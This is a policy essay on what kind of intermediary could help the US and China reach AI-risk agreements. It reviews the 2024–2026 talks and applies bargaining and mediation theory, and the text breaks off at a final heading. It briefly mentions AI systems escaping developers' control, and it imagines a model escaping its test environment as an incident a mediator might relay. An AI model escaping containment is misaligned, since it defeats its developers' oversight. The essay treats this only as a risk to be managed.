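# What kind of intermediary could broker United States and China agreements on AI risk

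## The talks so far and the jobs an intermediary can do

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and since 2024 their governments have held occasional official talks about its dangers. These include AI systems escaping their developers' control, criminals or terrorists using AI, and AI controlling weapons. So far the talks have produced a few short statements, a dialogue and an agreement to open an alert line. None of these is a treaty, and no outsider checks whether either side keeps its commitments.

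Rival states sometimes turn to an intermediary, any third party that helps them reach or keep an agreement. The Vatican, Switzerland, Norway and private groups of scientists have done this in other disputes. Whether an intermediary could help the United States and China on AI risk depends on what the two governments have achieved by themselves and what stops them from going further.

### The official record, 2024 to 2026

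American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the meeting the previous November. The delegations issued no joint statement. According to the separate accounts the two governments gave afterwards, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry.

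Six months later, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with producing this statement. That may give the talks too much credit, since it is clearer that they came first than that they led to the statement. The commitment covers only the decision to launch. Both militaries remain free to use AI in early warning, intelligence and strike planning, all of which influence that decision. The leaders did not define their terms or provide a way for either side to confirm the other's compliance. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has proposed bringing in other nuclear powers such as Britain, France and Russia, and working out detailed rules for assessing and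 controlling the risk. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

After Geneva the two governments held no further formal talks on AI risk for two years. President Donald Trump then visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, and China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had had a "constructive exchange" on AI and had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue. The ministry gave no scope or agenda. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, listed talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements and said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety. As aisafetychina pointed out, that phrase leaves room for a wider agenda, which might include what the two countries' own developers do.

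Bessent thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials would hold the Trump administration's first AI dialogue before Xi's visit to Washington.

That first session, in New York in September, was part of the eighth round of trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges", the usual formula. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry confirmed that the AI dialogue was held under the trade consultation mechanism. On the American side, Bessent pressed for the alert line at the same talks. So economic officials led the discussion of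 AI in both delegations, and a serious tariff dispute could plausibly stall the AI talks too.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on the Friday night, and China's State Council published its own version on the Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which match almost clause for clause. Both governments agreed to a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to a bilateral communication channel for incidents (the "incident channel").

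The American and Chinese texts differ in two places. The Americans wrote "super intelligence", or SI, where the Chinese wrote AI, although the White House presented the new term as one both leaders had agreed to use, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also promised the next exchange "by" November 2026, while the State Council promised it "in" November.

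The preposition probably matters more than the name. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the American phrase to mean the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen that month, but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a "next round" of the dialogue, which sounds like a separate session of officials. On IANS's reading, a government that wanted to do very little could keep the American version of the promise with a few minutes of conversation between the leaders.

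Neither text obliges anyone to change what a laboratory builds or releases. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government had defined an incident. China's foreign ministry separately announced that the two militaries would get a memorandum on crisis communications, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The report found no major breakthroughs at the summit. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

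The autumn brought more detail about what officials hoped to discuss, though little about when. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry for the date of the dialogue's first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to "the competent department", according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*, a brief item from a Chinese financial news site. The commentary account Yuyuan Tantian, which belongs to China's state broadcaster, had a better source. In 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side explained that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specifics in November. The account then suggested three topics:

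- a shared scale for grading AI risks, beginning with what counts as a "major" one
- rules for reporting incidents, including deadlines and consequences for staying silent
- a broader setting for the talks, so that more countries have a voice

Bessent gave his own list on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said the dialogue would also help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". His list overlaps with China's on incidents but not on bringing in other countries.

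Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His wording leaves the exact scope unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him referring first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", then to launching a "major military operation". The first phrase would include a drone choosing a target, while the last might cover only the order that starts a campaign.

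China's published account is even vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presented this as Xi's own view and mentioned neither an agreement nor military decisions. There appears to be no joint text. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. For now, the safest description is an American report of a spoken understanding, which China has not publicly contradicted.

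It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. Neither government seems to have announced a session, and on 24 November a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed it as scheduled for that month. If the presidents' hour in Shenzhen counts as the "next exchange", the American version of the promise was kept, but the Chinese version may not have been. The Caixin essay, by the law scholar Gilad Abiri, argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, on which they have so far agreed nothing.

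The next fixed date is mid-December, when Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. AsiaOne's account of the agenda includes the tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, but no AI item. The wider summit looks unpromising too. In *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, published in July, Patrick (2026) cited unnamed sources who said the United States had hollowed out the G20 agenda and was treating the event largely as a setting for the two leaders.

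### What divides the two governments

Chips are the most concrete dispute. Training and running advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised processors. The best come from the American company Nvidia, and the US government restricts which ones Chinese buyers can get. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened those restrictions again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that both sides might prefer to start with something easy.

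American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Before the Washington summit, Asia Times listed intellectual property protection at the top of the agenda, alongside the risks of frontier models (those at or near the highest level of capability). These two topics conflict because useful talks about a frontier model's risks require some openness about how it works and fails, while a government that suspects theft will want its companies to disclose less.

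The third dispute is over who should make the rules. On 23 October Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A month earlier Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, had welcomed dialogue but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) adds that the United States had asked the G20 not to govern AI. An intermediary that looks like the beginnings of a world regulator would therefore be harder for Washington to accept, whatever its merits.

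There is also a less visible disagreement about what the danger is. In May, Bessent described the aim as keeping powerful models from non-state actors, which would make models that anyone can download an obvious target. According to a summary by aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wants the talks to cover cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command, but warns against using "AI security" as a reason to treat open-source models as a security matter. Cai speaks as an academic, not for the government.

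### Two obstacles to any bargain

A deal could still be possible. Failure to agree harms both sides in some way, so in principle there should be terms that both prefer to failure. The political scientist James Fearon examined why states fail to agree on such terms in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*. His two main explanations, hidden information and the commitment problem, also apply to disputes well short of war.

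Suppose the two governments are arguing over shared rules for testing AI models, and each possible outcome has a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores closer to what the United States wants. Without a deal, the outcome would score *p*, and the failure to agree would also make the United States lose *a* and China lose *c*, measured on the same scale. The United States then gains from any deal above *p* − *a*, and China from any deal below *p* + *c*. Both gain from any deal between those limits, a range of width *a* + *c*.

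Hidden information about resolve can keep the two countries from finding a deal both would accept. Resolve is a side's willingness to bear the costs of no agreement rather than concede, so a resolute China is one with a small *c*. China knows its own *c*, but the United States has to guess. In an invented example, *p* is 0.5, *a* is 0.1, and *c* is 0.1 if China is resolute or 0.4 if it is not. A resolute China will accept any demand up to 0.6, and an irresolute one will accept any demand up to 0.9. If the United States asks for 0.6, it is certain to get it. If it asks for 0.9, an irresolute China will accept, but a resolute one will refuse and the talks will break down, an outcome worth 0.4 to the United States.

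If the American negotiators think the chance of facing an irresolute China is above 40 per cent, they do better on average by making the bigger demand. If China is in fact resolute, that sensible choice wrecks a deal both sides would have accepted. China can't prevent this by announcing that it is resolute, because an irresolute China would gain by announcing the same thing. The same problem arises when China has to guess at American resolve.

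Chips are a current example. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own, and he judged them "probably many years behind". Asia Times reported that the prevailing Chinese view is that tighter controls only push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency. If that is right, China can withstand a long stalemate and its *c* is small, but if Bessent is right, the stalemate hurts China a good deal. Each side would have reason to say this even if it didn't believe it. The low orders don't settle much either, since a confident buyer and a proud but struggling one might both hold back.

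The commitment problem is the difficulty of reaching a deal when either side would later gain by breaking it. It can sink an agreement even when both sides know everything about each other's resolve. Roughly, a government with only its own interest in mind will keep a promise if

*g* < *d* × *L*

where *g* is what it would gain by breaking the promise, *d* is the chance that the other side finds out, and *L* is what it would then lose. If *d* or *L* is close to zero, the promise rests on goodwill. Each side can work this out about the other in advance, and so may refuse to sign.

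Under the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, *g* could be large, because a weapon that doesn't wait for a human can react faster in a fight. *d* is small, because a drone with a human supervisor looks much like one without from the outside. *L* is unknown, because nobody has named a penalty. The understanding will probably hold where commanders want human control for their own reasons, as they very likely do with nuclear weapons. It is much less likely to hold for air defence or drone swarms, where seconds matter.

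This problem gets worse over time, because a country that pulls ahead in AI may find that a deal it signed as an equal no longer suits it, and its rival can see that coming. Promises between individual leaders also expire. Ng reported that Trump assured Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem while both men stayed in charge, but Trump's term ends in January 2029.

### Five jobs for an intermediary

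"Mediation" covers several kinds of work, and a candidate who suits one may be hopeless at another. It helps to separate five jobs:

1. Host: provide a place to meet, and take no part in the substance.
2. Carry messages: pass offers, questions and warnings between the two sides.
3. Propose terms: draft wording or a compromise that neither side wants to be the first to put forward.
4. Guarantee: promise to act if one side breaks the agreement, for instance by penalising the offender.
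5. Check compliance: gather evidence on whether each side is keeping its commitments, and report it.

Diplomats call the first two jobs "good offices." A mediator goes further by taking part in the bargaining, passing information or proposing terms, but cannot impose a decision. A guarantor does the fourth job, and the fifth is verification.

Hosting is the easiest job for an intermediary to do and currently the least needed. Since May the two governments have met in Beijing, New York, Washington and Shenzhen without a third party present, which some take as proof that they need no intermediary. A host would matter more if the visits stopped, as AI talks did for two years after Geneva.

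Carrying messages can help with hidden information, but only if the listener has some reason to believe the messenger. A government that would bluff its rival about its resolve would bluff a go-between too. A messenger could also help in an emergency. Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, warns that one country could misread the other's malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. An attacker would also claim it was an accident, so that assurance might carry more weight from someone with independent knowledge of the facts. The incident channel gives the two governments a direct line for such warnings, and Yuyuan Tantian's commentary mentions a good number of third-party organisations already shuttling between the countries.

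Proposing terms is difficult partly because it matters who writes them. The United States itself proposed the alert system, and China agreed to a version of it, so an outside drafter isn't always necessary. But Cai warns that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk-assessment frameworks that the United States defines alone. China might be more willing to consider a grading scale for AI risks if someone other than the United States wrote it. The writer would need solid technical knowledge, which most traditional mediators don't have on staff.

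The last two jobs, guarantor and checker, address the commitment problem. A guarantor raises *L*, the loss from getting caught. This requires leverage, meaning the ability to reward agreement or penalize refusal, and very few third parties have much of it over either the United States or China, let alone both. A checker raises *d*, the chance of getting caught, and needs access and expertise more than power.

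The main obstacle is access. A host asks the two governments for almost nothing, whereas a checker might ask to see test results, data centres or military procedures that each guards from the other. Kratsios's objection to global governance would hardly apply to a host but could rule out a checker. Different parties could do these jobs. One country could host the talks, scientists from several others could draft the definitions, and the two governments could do the checking themselves.

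## The case for an impartial intermediary

The conventional view is that a mediator should have no stake in which side comes out ahead. The political scientist Oran Young argued in 1967 that a third party has a meaningful role only if both sides see it as having "nothing to gain from aiding either protagonist". Alexander Haig, the US Secretary of State who tried to mediate between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982, also thought an honest broker had to be neutral above all. In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), the political scientist Andrew Kydd quotes both men but argues that the parties will not believe an impartial mediator.

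Kydd, following Young, defines an impartial mediator fairly narrowly, as one that is indifferent between any two outcomes that the two sides rank in opposite order. Such a mediator may still badly want an agreement. A country could fear an AI catastrophe as much as anyone and still be impartial about whether the terms favour American or Chinese companies.

The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012), its standard advice for mediators, calls impartiality a "cornerstone" and says a mediator should have no material interest in the outcome. It advises mediators to refuse outside support if the conditions would compromise their impartiality, to keep their distance from anyone punishing either side, and to hand over to another mediator if they can't stay impartial. The advice about punishment makes it hard for one body to be both mediator and guarantor.

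The guidance also distinguishes impartiality from neutrality. A UN mediator must uphold certain principles and may have to tell the parties so. An organisation that favours worldwide AI rules could therefore treat both governments fairly and still be unwelcome in Washington.

It is hard for an intermediary to have no material interest in AI. A country that makes advanced chips, or the machines that produce them, gains or loses money depending on what the United States and China decide about export controls. A papal mediator is appealing partly because the Vatican sells no chips and trains no frontier models.

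### Access, candour and saving face

Supporters of impartial mediation expect three benefits, one of which is access. Mediation needs the consent of both sides, and a government is unlikely to admit a third party it expects to work against it. According to the UN guidance, consent can come in steps, starting with a single issue, and some governments refuse because they see mediation as outside interference. Washington and Beijing already limit the scope of their own talks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the September session in New York left out chip export controls. A mediator might likewise have to begin with AI incidents alone.

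Each side can also accept an outsider's proposal without seeming to yield to its rival. This probably matters more for a scale that grades AI risks than for small measures, such as the alert line that China accepted from the United States, because the scale's author would influence which country's systems look dangerous.

Candour is the benefit with the most theory behind it. Each side can tell the mediator things it would not tell its rival. The obvious objection is that a government that bluffs its rival would bluff a mediator too. Economists call such statements cheap talk. The speaker gives up nothing by making them, so listeners believe them only if the speaker has no motive to lie.

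### How hiding information can make honesty pay

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) works out when a mediator can overcome this objection. The mediator in the model has no preference between the sides, no information of its own, no money to offer and no power to enforce anything. Each side tells the mediator privately, truthfully or not, whether it is strong or weak. The mediator then either recommends how to divide what is in dispute or walks out. If either side refuses the recommendation or the mediator walks out, conflict follows and harms both sides.

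*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) puts numbers on this model. Two sides divide 100 points, and conflict destroys 30 of them. Two sides of equal strength then get 35 each, while a strong side facing a weak one gets all 70. Each side knows its own strength and thinks the other is equally likely to be strong or weak.

A strong side that knows nothing more expects 52.5 points from conflict, the average of 70 and 35, so it will reject an even split. The mediator therefore needs to know who is strong. But a weak side has a reason to claim it is strong, because strong sides get better offers.

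Suppose the mediator hides nothing. If the two reports match, it proposes 50–50, and if they differ, it proposes 70–30 in favour of the strong side. To deter false claims, it walks out half the time when both sides claim to be strong. A weak side that reports honestly gets 50 against a weak opponent and 30 against a strong one, an average of 40. If it claims to be strong, it gets 70 against a weak opponent. Against a strong one, it gets 50 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 25. Lying yields 47.5 on average, so the weak side does better by lying than by reporting honestly.

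Now suppose that when one side reports strength and the other weakness, the mediator proposes 50–50 three times in eight, and 70–30 otherwise. An honest weak side now averages 37.5 against a strong opponent, and 43.75 overall. A weak side that lies averages only 62.5 against a weak opponent, because the mediator sometimes offers it an even split. Its overall average is also 43.75, so it no longer gains by lying.

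| What the mediator does | Weak side's average if honest | Weak side's average if it claims strength | Chance of a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides nothing; walks out on half of strong pairs | 40 | 47.5 | Weak sides lie, so the scheme fails |
| Hides weakness three times in eight; walks out on half of strong pairs | 43.75 | 43.75 | 87.5% |
| Hides nothing; walks out on four-fifths of strong pairs | 40 | 40 | 80% |

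The strong side must also be willing to accept an even split when the mediator proposes one. It can't tell whether its opponent is also strong, or is weak and the mediator is hiding it. Under the mediator's rule, the odds are four to three that the opponent is strong, so conflict is worth 50 points on average, the same as the even split, and the strong side may as well accept. If it knew the opponent was weak, it would refuse, because conflict would then be worth 70.

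Talks then fail only when both sides are strong and the mediator walks out. Both sides are strong a quarter of the time, and the mediator walks out in half of those cases, so the chance of a deal is 87.5 per cent. A mediator who hides nothing can also get honest reports, but only by walking out in four-fifths of the cases where both sides are strong. That lowers the chance of a deal to 80 per cent, the best that simple direct talks can achieve in this example.

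More surprisingly, a mediator with no power to enforce decisions reaches a deal as often as an arbitrator who has it. An arbitrator would impose a split of 62.5 to 37.5 on a strong side and a weak one, even though the strong side would rather fight for 70. A mediator can't impose that split, but it sometimes proposes 70 for the strong side and sometimes 50, which gives the strong side the same average. Both reach a deal 87.5 per cent of the time. Hörner and colleagues proved that this equality holds throughout their model.

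In the model, a deal is final once both sides accept it, so the mediator solves only the problem of hidden information and does nothing to stop a government from breaking an AI agreement two years later. With these payoffs, hiding information also helps only when the chance that a side is strong is between 40 and about 57 per cent. Below that range, a strong side offered half would suspect a weak opponent and fight. Above it, both sides would accept an even split without a mediator.

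The value of an intermediary also depends on what each side is hiding. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, reached the opposite conclusion, that the incentive to lie to a go-between cancels any advantage of having one. Hörner and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that each side in Fey and Ramsay's model hides how costly conflict would be for itself, while each side in their own model hides its strength, which also determines what its opponent would get from conflict.

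A confidential mediator could probably do little about hidden resolve, such as how long a stalemate Chinese leaders would tolerate, but it might do more about hidden capability. For example, if China's own chips are better than Washington believes, that changes what the United States can expect without an agreement.

### Whether a peace-seeker would walk out

The scheme depends on the mediator sometimes withholding a proposal that it knows both sides would accept, which seems unnatural for a mediator. When both sides report that they are strong, an even split would give each of them 50 points instead of 35, but half the time the mediator has to withhold that proposal and let the talks fail.

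Kydd objects that such a mediator is an automaton, because anyone who wanted to prevent conflict would not deliberately cause it when a solution was available. But if the mediator always proposed the even split instead of quitting, a weak side could average 56.25 points by claiming to be strong, compared with 43.75 by being honest. Every weak side would then claim to be strong, making the reports worthless. Hörner and colleagues accept that a mediator who can't commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks.

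Casella and colleagues tested this with students. In the sessions using the numbers above, 72 people played the game by talking directly, through a computer that followed the ideal rule, and through another participant acting as mediator. The human mediators earned most when both sides accepted a proposal, less for walking out, and least when someone refused. After two claims of strength they walked out 36 per cent of the time, compared with the computer's 50 per cent, which is the lean toward peace that Kydd would expect. Pairs with a human mediator reached a deal in 50 per cent of rounds, the lowest rate of the three formats. These mediators were untrained and met new players each round, so a professional might do better.

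The computer had no such weakness, and everyone could see its rule on a screen. Weak players were more honest with it, with 57 per cent admitting their weakness, compared with 31 per cent in direct talks with an opponent. But deals were no more common, at 55 per cent with the computer and 57 per cent in direct talks. Strong players who had reported honestly refused more than a third of the even splits they were offered. In theory, accepting and refusing were worth the same to them, so even a slight suspicion that some weak players were lying made refusal the better choice.

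Casella and colleagues suggest giving the players a clearer reason to comply. In the example, the mediator could walk out on 55 per cent of strong pairs and hide weakness 33 per cent of the time. Honesty and acceptance would then both have slightly higher payoffs than the alternatives, and the chance of a deal would fall only to about 86 per cent. But these margins are well under one point, and real governments would probably need much larger ones.

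A mediator might bind itself through reputation, which Casella and colleagues think plausible for professionals who expect to handle many disputes. But future clients would have to see that the mediator followed its rule, and confidentiality makes that difficult, since outsiders see only that talks failed, not what the parties reported. The rule's randomness makes it harder still, because after one or two strong pairs, a mediator who always gave in and made a proposal would look the same as an honest one whose coin had come up "propose". A single negotiation between the United States and China would provide hardly any record.

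A fixed procedure looks more promising in theory. The two governments could agree in advance on what the mediator will do with each combination of reports, as the players did with the computer. But two presidents seem unlikely to leave an AI agreement to a lottery. They would more easily accept a mandate that expires on a set date, but this does little to encourage honesty, because it exposes both sides to failure without making failure more likely for a side that exaggerates.

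The UN guidance does advise mediators to keep the option of withdrawing, but for different reasons: bad faith, terms that conflict with international law, or outsiders manipulating the process. It also advises them to weigh withdrawal against the value of keeping the parties in talks. This is sensible, but it leaves the mediator to decide case by case, and the model requires a mediator who has given up that freedom.

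The United States and China could also get around a mediator's walk-out by talking directly, as they already do. If a mediator quit on Monday, Bessent could call He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier he negotiates with, on Tuesday, and a side that had exaggerated its strength would lose only a day. The threat to quit would work only if both governments agreed not to reopen the issue directly for some time, and they would have strong reasons to break that agreement.

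### What the two governments might confide

The secrets that best fit the model are about capability: how far each country's unreleased systems are ahead of its public ones, how many advanced chips it has, and how soon it could do without the other's technology. A mediator who knew these things could propose limits that both governments would prefer to no limits, without telling either how far ahead or behind it was. But chips are central to judging which country is stronger, and the two governments have so far kept export controls out of their AI talks.

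Incidents are a more likely place to start, since the two governments have already agreed to a channel for them. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposed system for incidents that threaten national security and names mistrust as an obstacle. A government that reports a serious failure admits a weakness, and the details might help its rival copy or attack the model.

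Suppose an American model escapes its test environment by a method that would also work on Chinese systems. The United States could describe the method to a mediator, who would warn both countries without naming the source. But if only these two countries reported incidents and China had reported nothing, it would know that the warning came from the American side. To hide the source better, the mediator could add incidents from other countries' laboratories or release warnings in batches, though the delay could be dangerous if a flaw were urgent.

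The model also doesn't explain why a government would report an incident honestly. Reporting gives the two sides nothing to divide, and a walk-out would punish the side that needed the warning as much as the side that stayed silent. Each government would have to expect useful warnings in return. That expectation might develop through practice with minor incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly argues for making a habit of talking before a serious incident.

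The mediator would also have to keep what it learned secret, an assumption already built into the model. A small office holding details of both countries' unreleased AI models would be an obvious target for spies, including those of the two governments. It would be safer to ask for much less, perhaps only the type of failure and the safeguard that stopped it, and to leave the code and the AI model with the developer.

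## The case for an intermediary who favours one side

The mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model knows only what the two sides report. Real mediators often know more, through embassies, contacts in other governments and sometimes spies. In Kydd's 2003 model, the mediator has some evidence of its own about one side's resolve and speaks to the other side about it. Kydd concluded that the listener should believe the mediator only if it is biased in the listener's favour, meaning that its preferences over the disputed outcome are closer to the listener's than to the opponent's.

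### Why a pure peacemaker lacks credibility

In the model, one side is satisfied with the status quo and must decide how much to concede to an opponent that may or may not be willing to fight. Larger concessions make conflict less likely, so a mediator that cares only about avoiding conflict will say the opponent is willing to fight, regardless of the evidence it has. The first side can work this out, so it ignores the warning even when the warning is true.

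A mediator that shares one side's aims doesn't want that side to concede more than it must. The mediator would tell that side if the opponent were bluffing, so the side has some reason to believe a warning that the opponent is not bluffing.

The following invented example illustrates the argument, and its numbers are not Kydd's. State A and an opponent are dividing 100 points, and A can demand 80 or 50. Any opponent will accept a demand for 50. A weak opponent will also accept a demand for 80, but a resolved one will fight, which leaves A with 30. A estimates a 0.4 chance that its opponent is resolved. The larger demand is worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60 on average, compared with a certain 50 from the smaller demand, so A demands 80 and runs a 40 per cent risk of conflict.

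Suppose a mediator has private evidence about A's opponent and reports it honestly, and A believes the report. With probability 0.6 the evidence suggests that the opponent is weak, and the chance that the opponent would fight is then only 0.1. With probability 0.4 it suggests that the opponent is resolved, and the chance is 0.85. After a report of "weak", A demands 80 and gets 75 on average. After "resolved", demanding 80 would bring an average of only 37.5, so A settles for 50. A's overall average is 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 50 = 65. Conflict now happens only when the evidence wrongly suggests that the opponent is weak, which is 6 per cent of the time.

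| What the mediator says | What A demands | A's average | Risk of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 60 | 40% |
| The truth, and A believes it | 80 after "weak", 50 after "resolved" | 65 | 6% |
| Always "resolved", and A believes it | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| Always "resolved", and A ignores it | 80 | 60 | 40% |

A pure peacemaker would prefer the outcome in the third row. But A does worse there than with no mediator, so it stops listening to the peacemaker, and both end up with the outcome in the fourth row.

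Now let the mediator give weight *b* to each point A receives and suffer a cost *c* if there is a conflict. When the evidence reads "resolved", honesty is easy, since it is better for A and also safer. The temptation comes when the evidence reads "weak". Telling the truth is then worth 75*b* − 0.1*c* to the mediator, and falsely warning A is worth 50*b*. The mediator is honest only if

25*b* ≥ 0.1*c*

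If *b* is zero, any dislike of conflict violates the condition. A mediator with no stake in the outcome and no dislike of conflict would have no reason to lie, but little reason to mediate.

A mild bias is enough in this example because the evidence is good. In Kydd's own illustration, the mediator's evidence is right only 60 per cent of the time, and the mediator suffers as much from conflict as the side it is advising. Under his formulas, the mediator must then care about the outcome at least 78 per cent as much as that side does. If the evidence were right 90 per cent of the time, the minimum would fall to about 17 per cent. Knowledge can therefore partly replace bias, which favours an intermediary with real expertise in AI over a merely friendly one.

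A mediator can also favour one side too strongly. If it is "more royalist than the king", in Kydd's phrase, it would urge that side to stand firm even against an opponent who really will fight. With the weaker evidence, this happens once the mediator cares roughly 1.4 times as much as the side it favours.

People drawn to the subject by fear of an AI catastrophe would struggle to meet this condition. Their *c* is very large, and many of them have no strong view on whether American or Chinese companies should do better, so their *b* is close to zero. If such a group told Washington that Beijing would walk out over some clause, Washington would have good reason to discount the warning. The group could still host a meeting or draft a definition, because neither job requires anyone to believe what it says about the other side's resolve.

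### Why the other side might agree to it

In the example, the opponent gains from mediation too, which may explain why a government would accept a mediator who prefers its rival. A resolved opponent always ends up in a fight without a mediator, but with one it gets the even split 85 per cent of the time. A weak opponent usually gets 20, the same as without a mediator, but one time in ten the evidence makes it look resolved and it gets 50.

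In a 2002 draft of the same paper, Kydd argued that in the 1999 Kosovo conflict NATO wanted a mediator biased against it, because only such a mediator could convince Serbia that NATO was serious. He added that even an irresolute government may accept a hostile mediator if refusing would look like admitting weakness.

The gain depends on A being willing to press without the mediator. If A had put the chance of a resolved opponent above 60 per cent, it would have asked for 50, and nobody would have fought. A mediator who then honestly reported that the opponent was weak could tempt A to press, creating a risk where there had been none. China might therefore reasonably refuse a mediator close to Washington if it thinks Washington now overrates Chinese resolve.

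The favoured side may also dislike having a biased mediator. Kydd's model predicts that a successful biased mediator gets larger concessions than usual from the side it favours, because that is the side it can persuade.

### Haig and Chernomyrdin

Kydd illustrates the theory with one warning that failed and one that worked. In the Falklands dispute, Haig tried to persuade Argentina's military rulers, who had seized the islands, that Britain would fight to get them back. He finally sent Vernon Walters, an American envoy, to say so in Spanish to the president, Leopoldo Galtieri. By Haig's account, Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Kydd argues that it was not believed because Haig sympathised with the British, as he later admitted, and would have wanted Argentina to back down whether or not Britain was bluffing.

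American records give this some support. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1982), Haig began a meeting with the junta on 17 April by complaining that some people in Argentina saw the Americans as Britain's agents, which he denied. He then predicted that the first shot would lead to mined Argentine ports, the isolation of the Argentine troops and an attack on the islands' airfield.

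But the same record suggests that Galtieri's disbelief may have had as much to do with what Haig said as with Haig himself. Haig also told the junta he was certain that the British wanted to be rid of the islands in the long run, and that everyone understood the islands would eventually go back to Argentina. Someone who heard this could conclude that Britain was unlikely to fight hard for something it meant to give away.

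Galtieri may also have found it hard to back down. According to Haig's account in Time, the navy had conceived the invasion and urged the junta to carry it out, leaving Galtieri to rescue a situation he had not created. If so, he might have refused to withdraw even if he had believed everything he was told.

The successful warning came in June 1999, after NATO had bombed Serbia for more than two months to stop its expulsion of Kosovo's Albanians. The Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, met the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, in Belgrade, and Milosevic then accepted NATO's terms. A Russian source said afterwards that the Russians had told Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Russia was Serbia's friend and opposed the bombing, so on Kydd's account it had no reason to exaggerate NATO's resolve.

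Stigler disputes this in *A Clear Victory for Air Power*. He argues that the prospect of continued and heavier bombing was the only military condition needed for Milosevic to settle, and that the signs of a coming ground invasion look clear only in hindsight. Kydd acknowledges this objection in a footnote, along with doubts about whether Russia was still on Milosevic's side by then. *The Conflict over Kosovo*, a study of why Milosevic settled when he did, lists the collapse of Russian support among the reasons. Chernomyrdin's visit would then have worked for a different reason. Milosevic would have given in because he had lost his protector, and whether he trusted what Chernomyrdin said about NATO would hardly have mattered.

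Even if Kydd reads both cases correctly, they test only the less surprising half of his theory, that a friendly mediator is more persuasive than a hostile one. Haig favoured Britain while trying to persuade Argentina, whereas Chernomyrdin favoured the Serbs he was trying to persuade. Neither man was impartial, so the cases can't show that an impartial mediator would have failed in Buenos Aires or Belgrade. Statistical comparisons of many mediations are better suited to that question.

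### When the problem is trust

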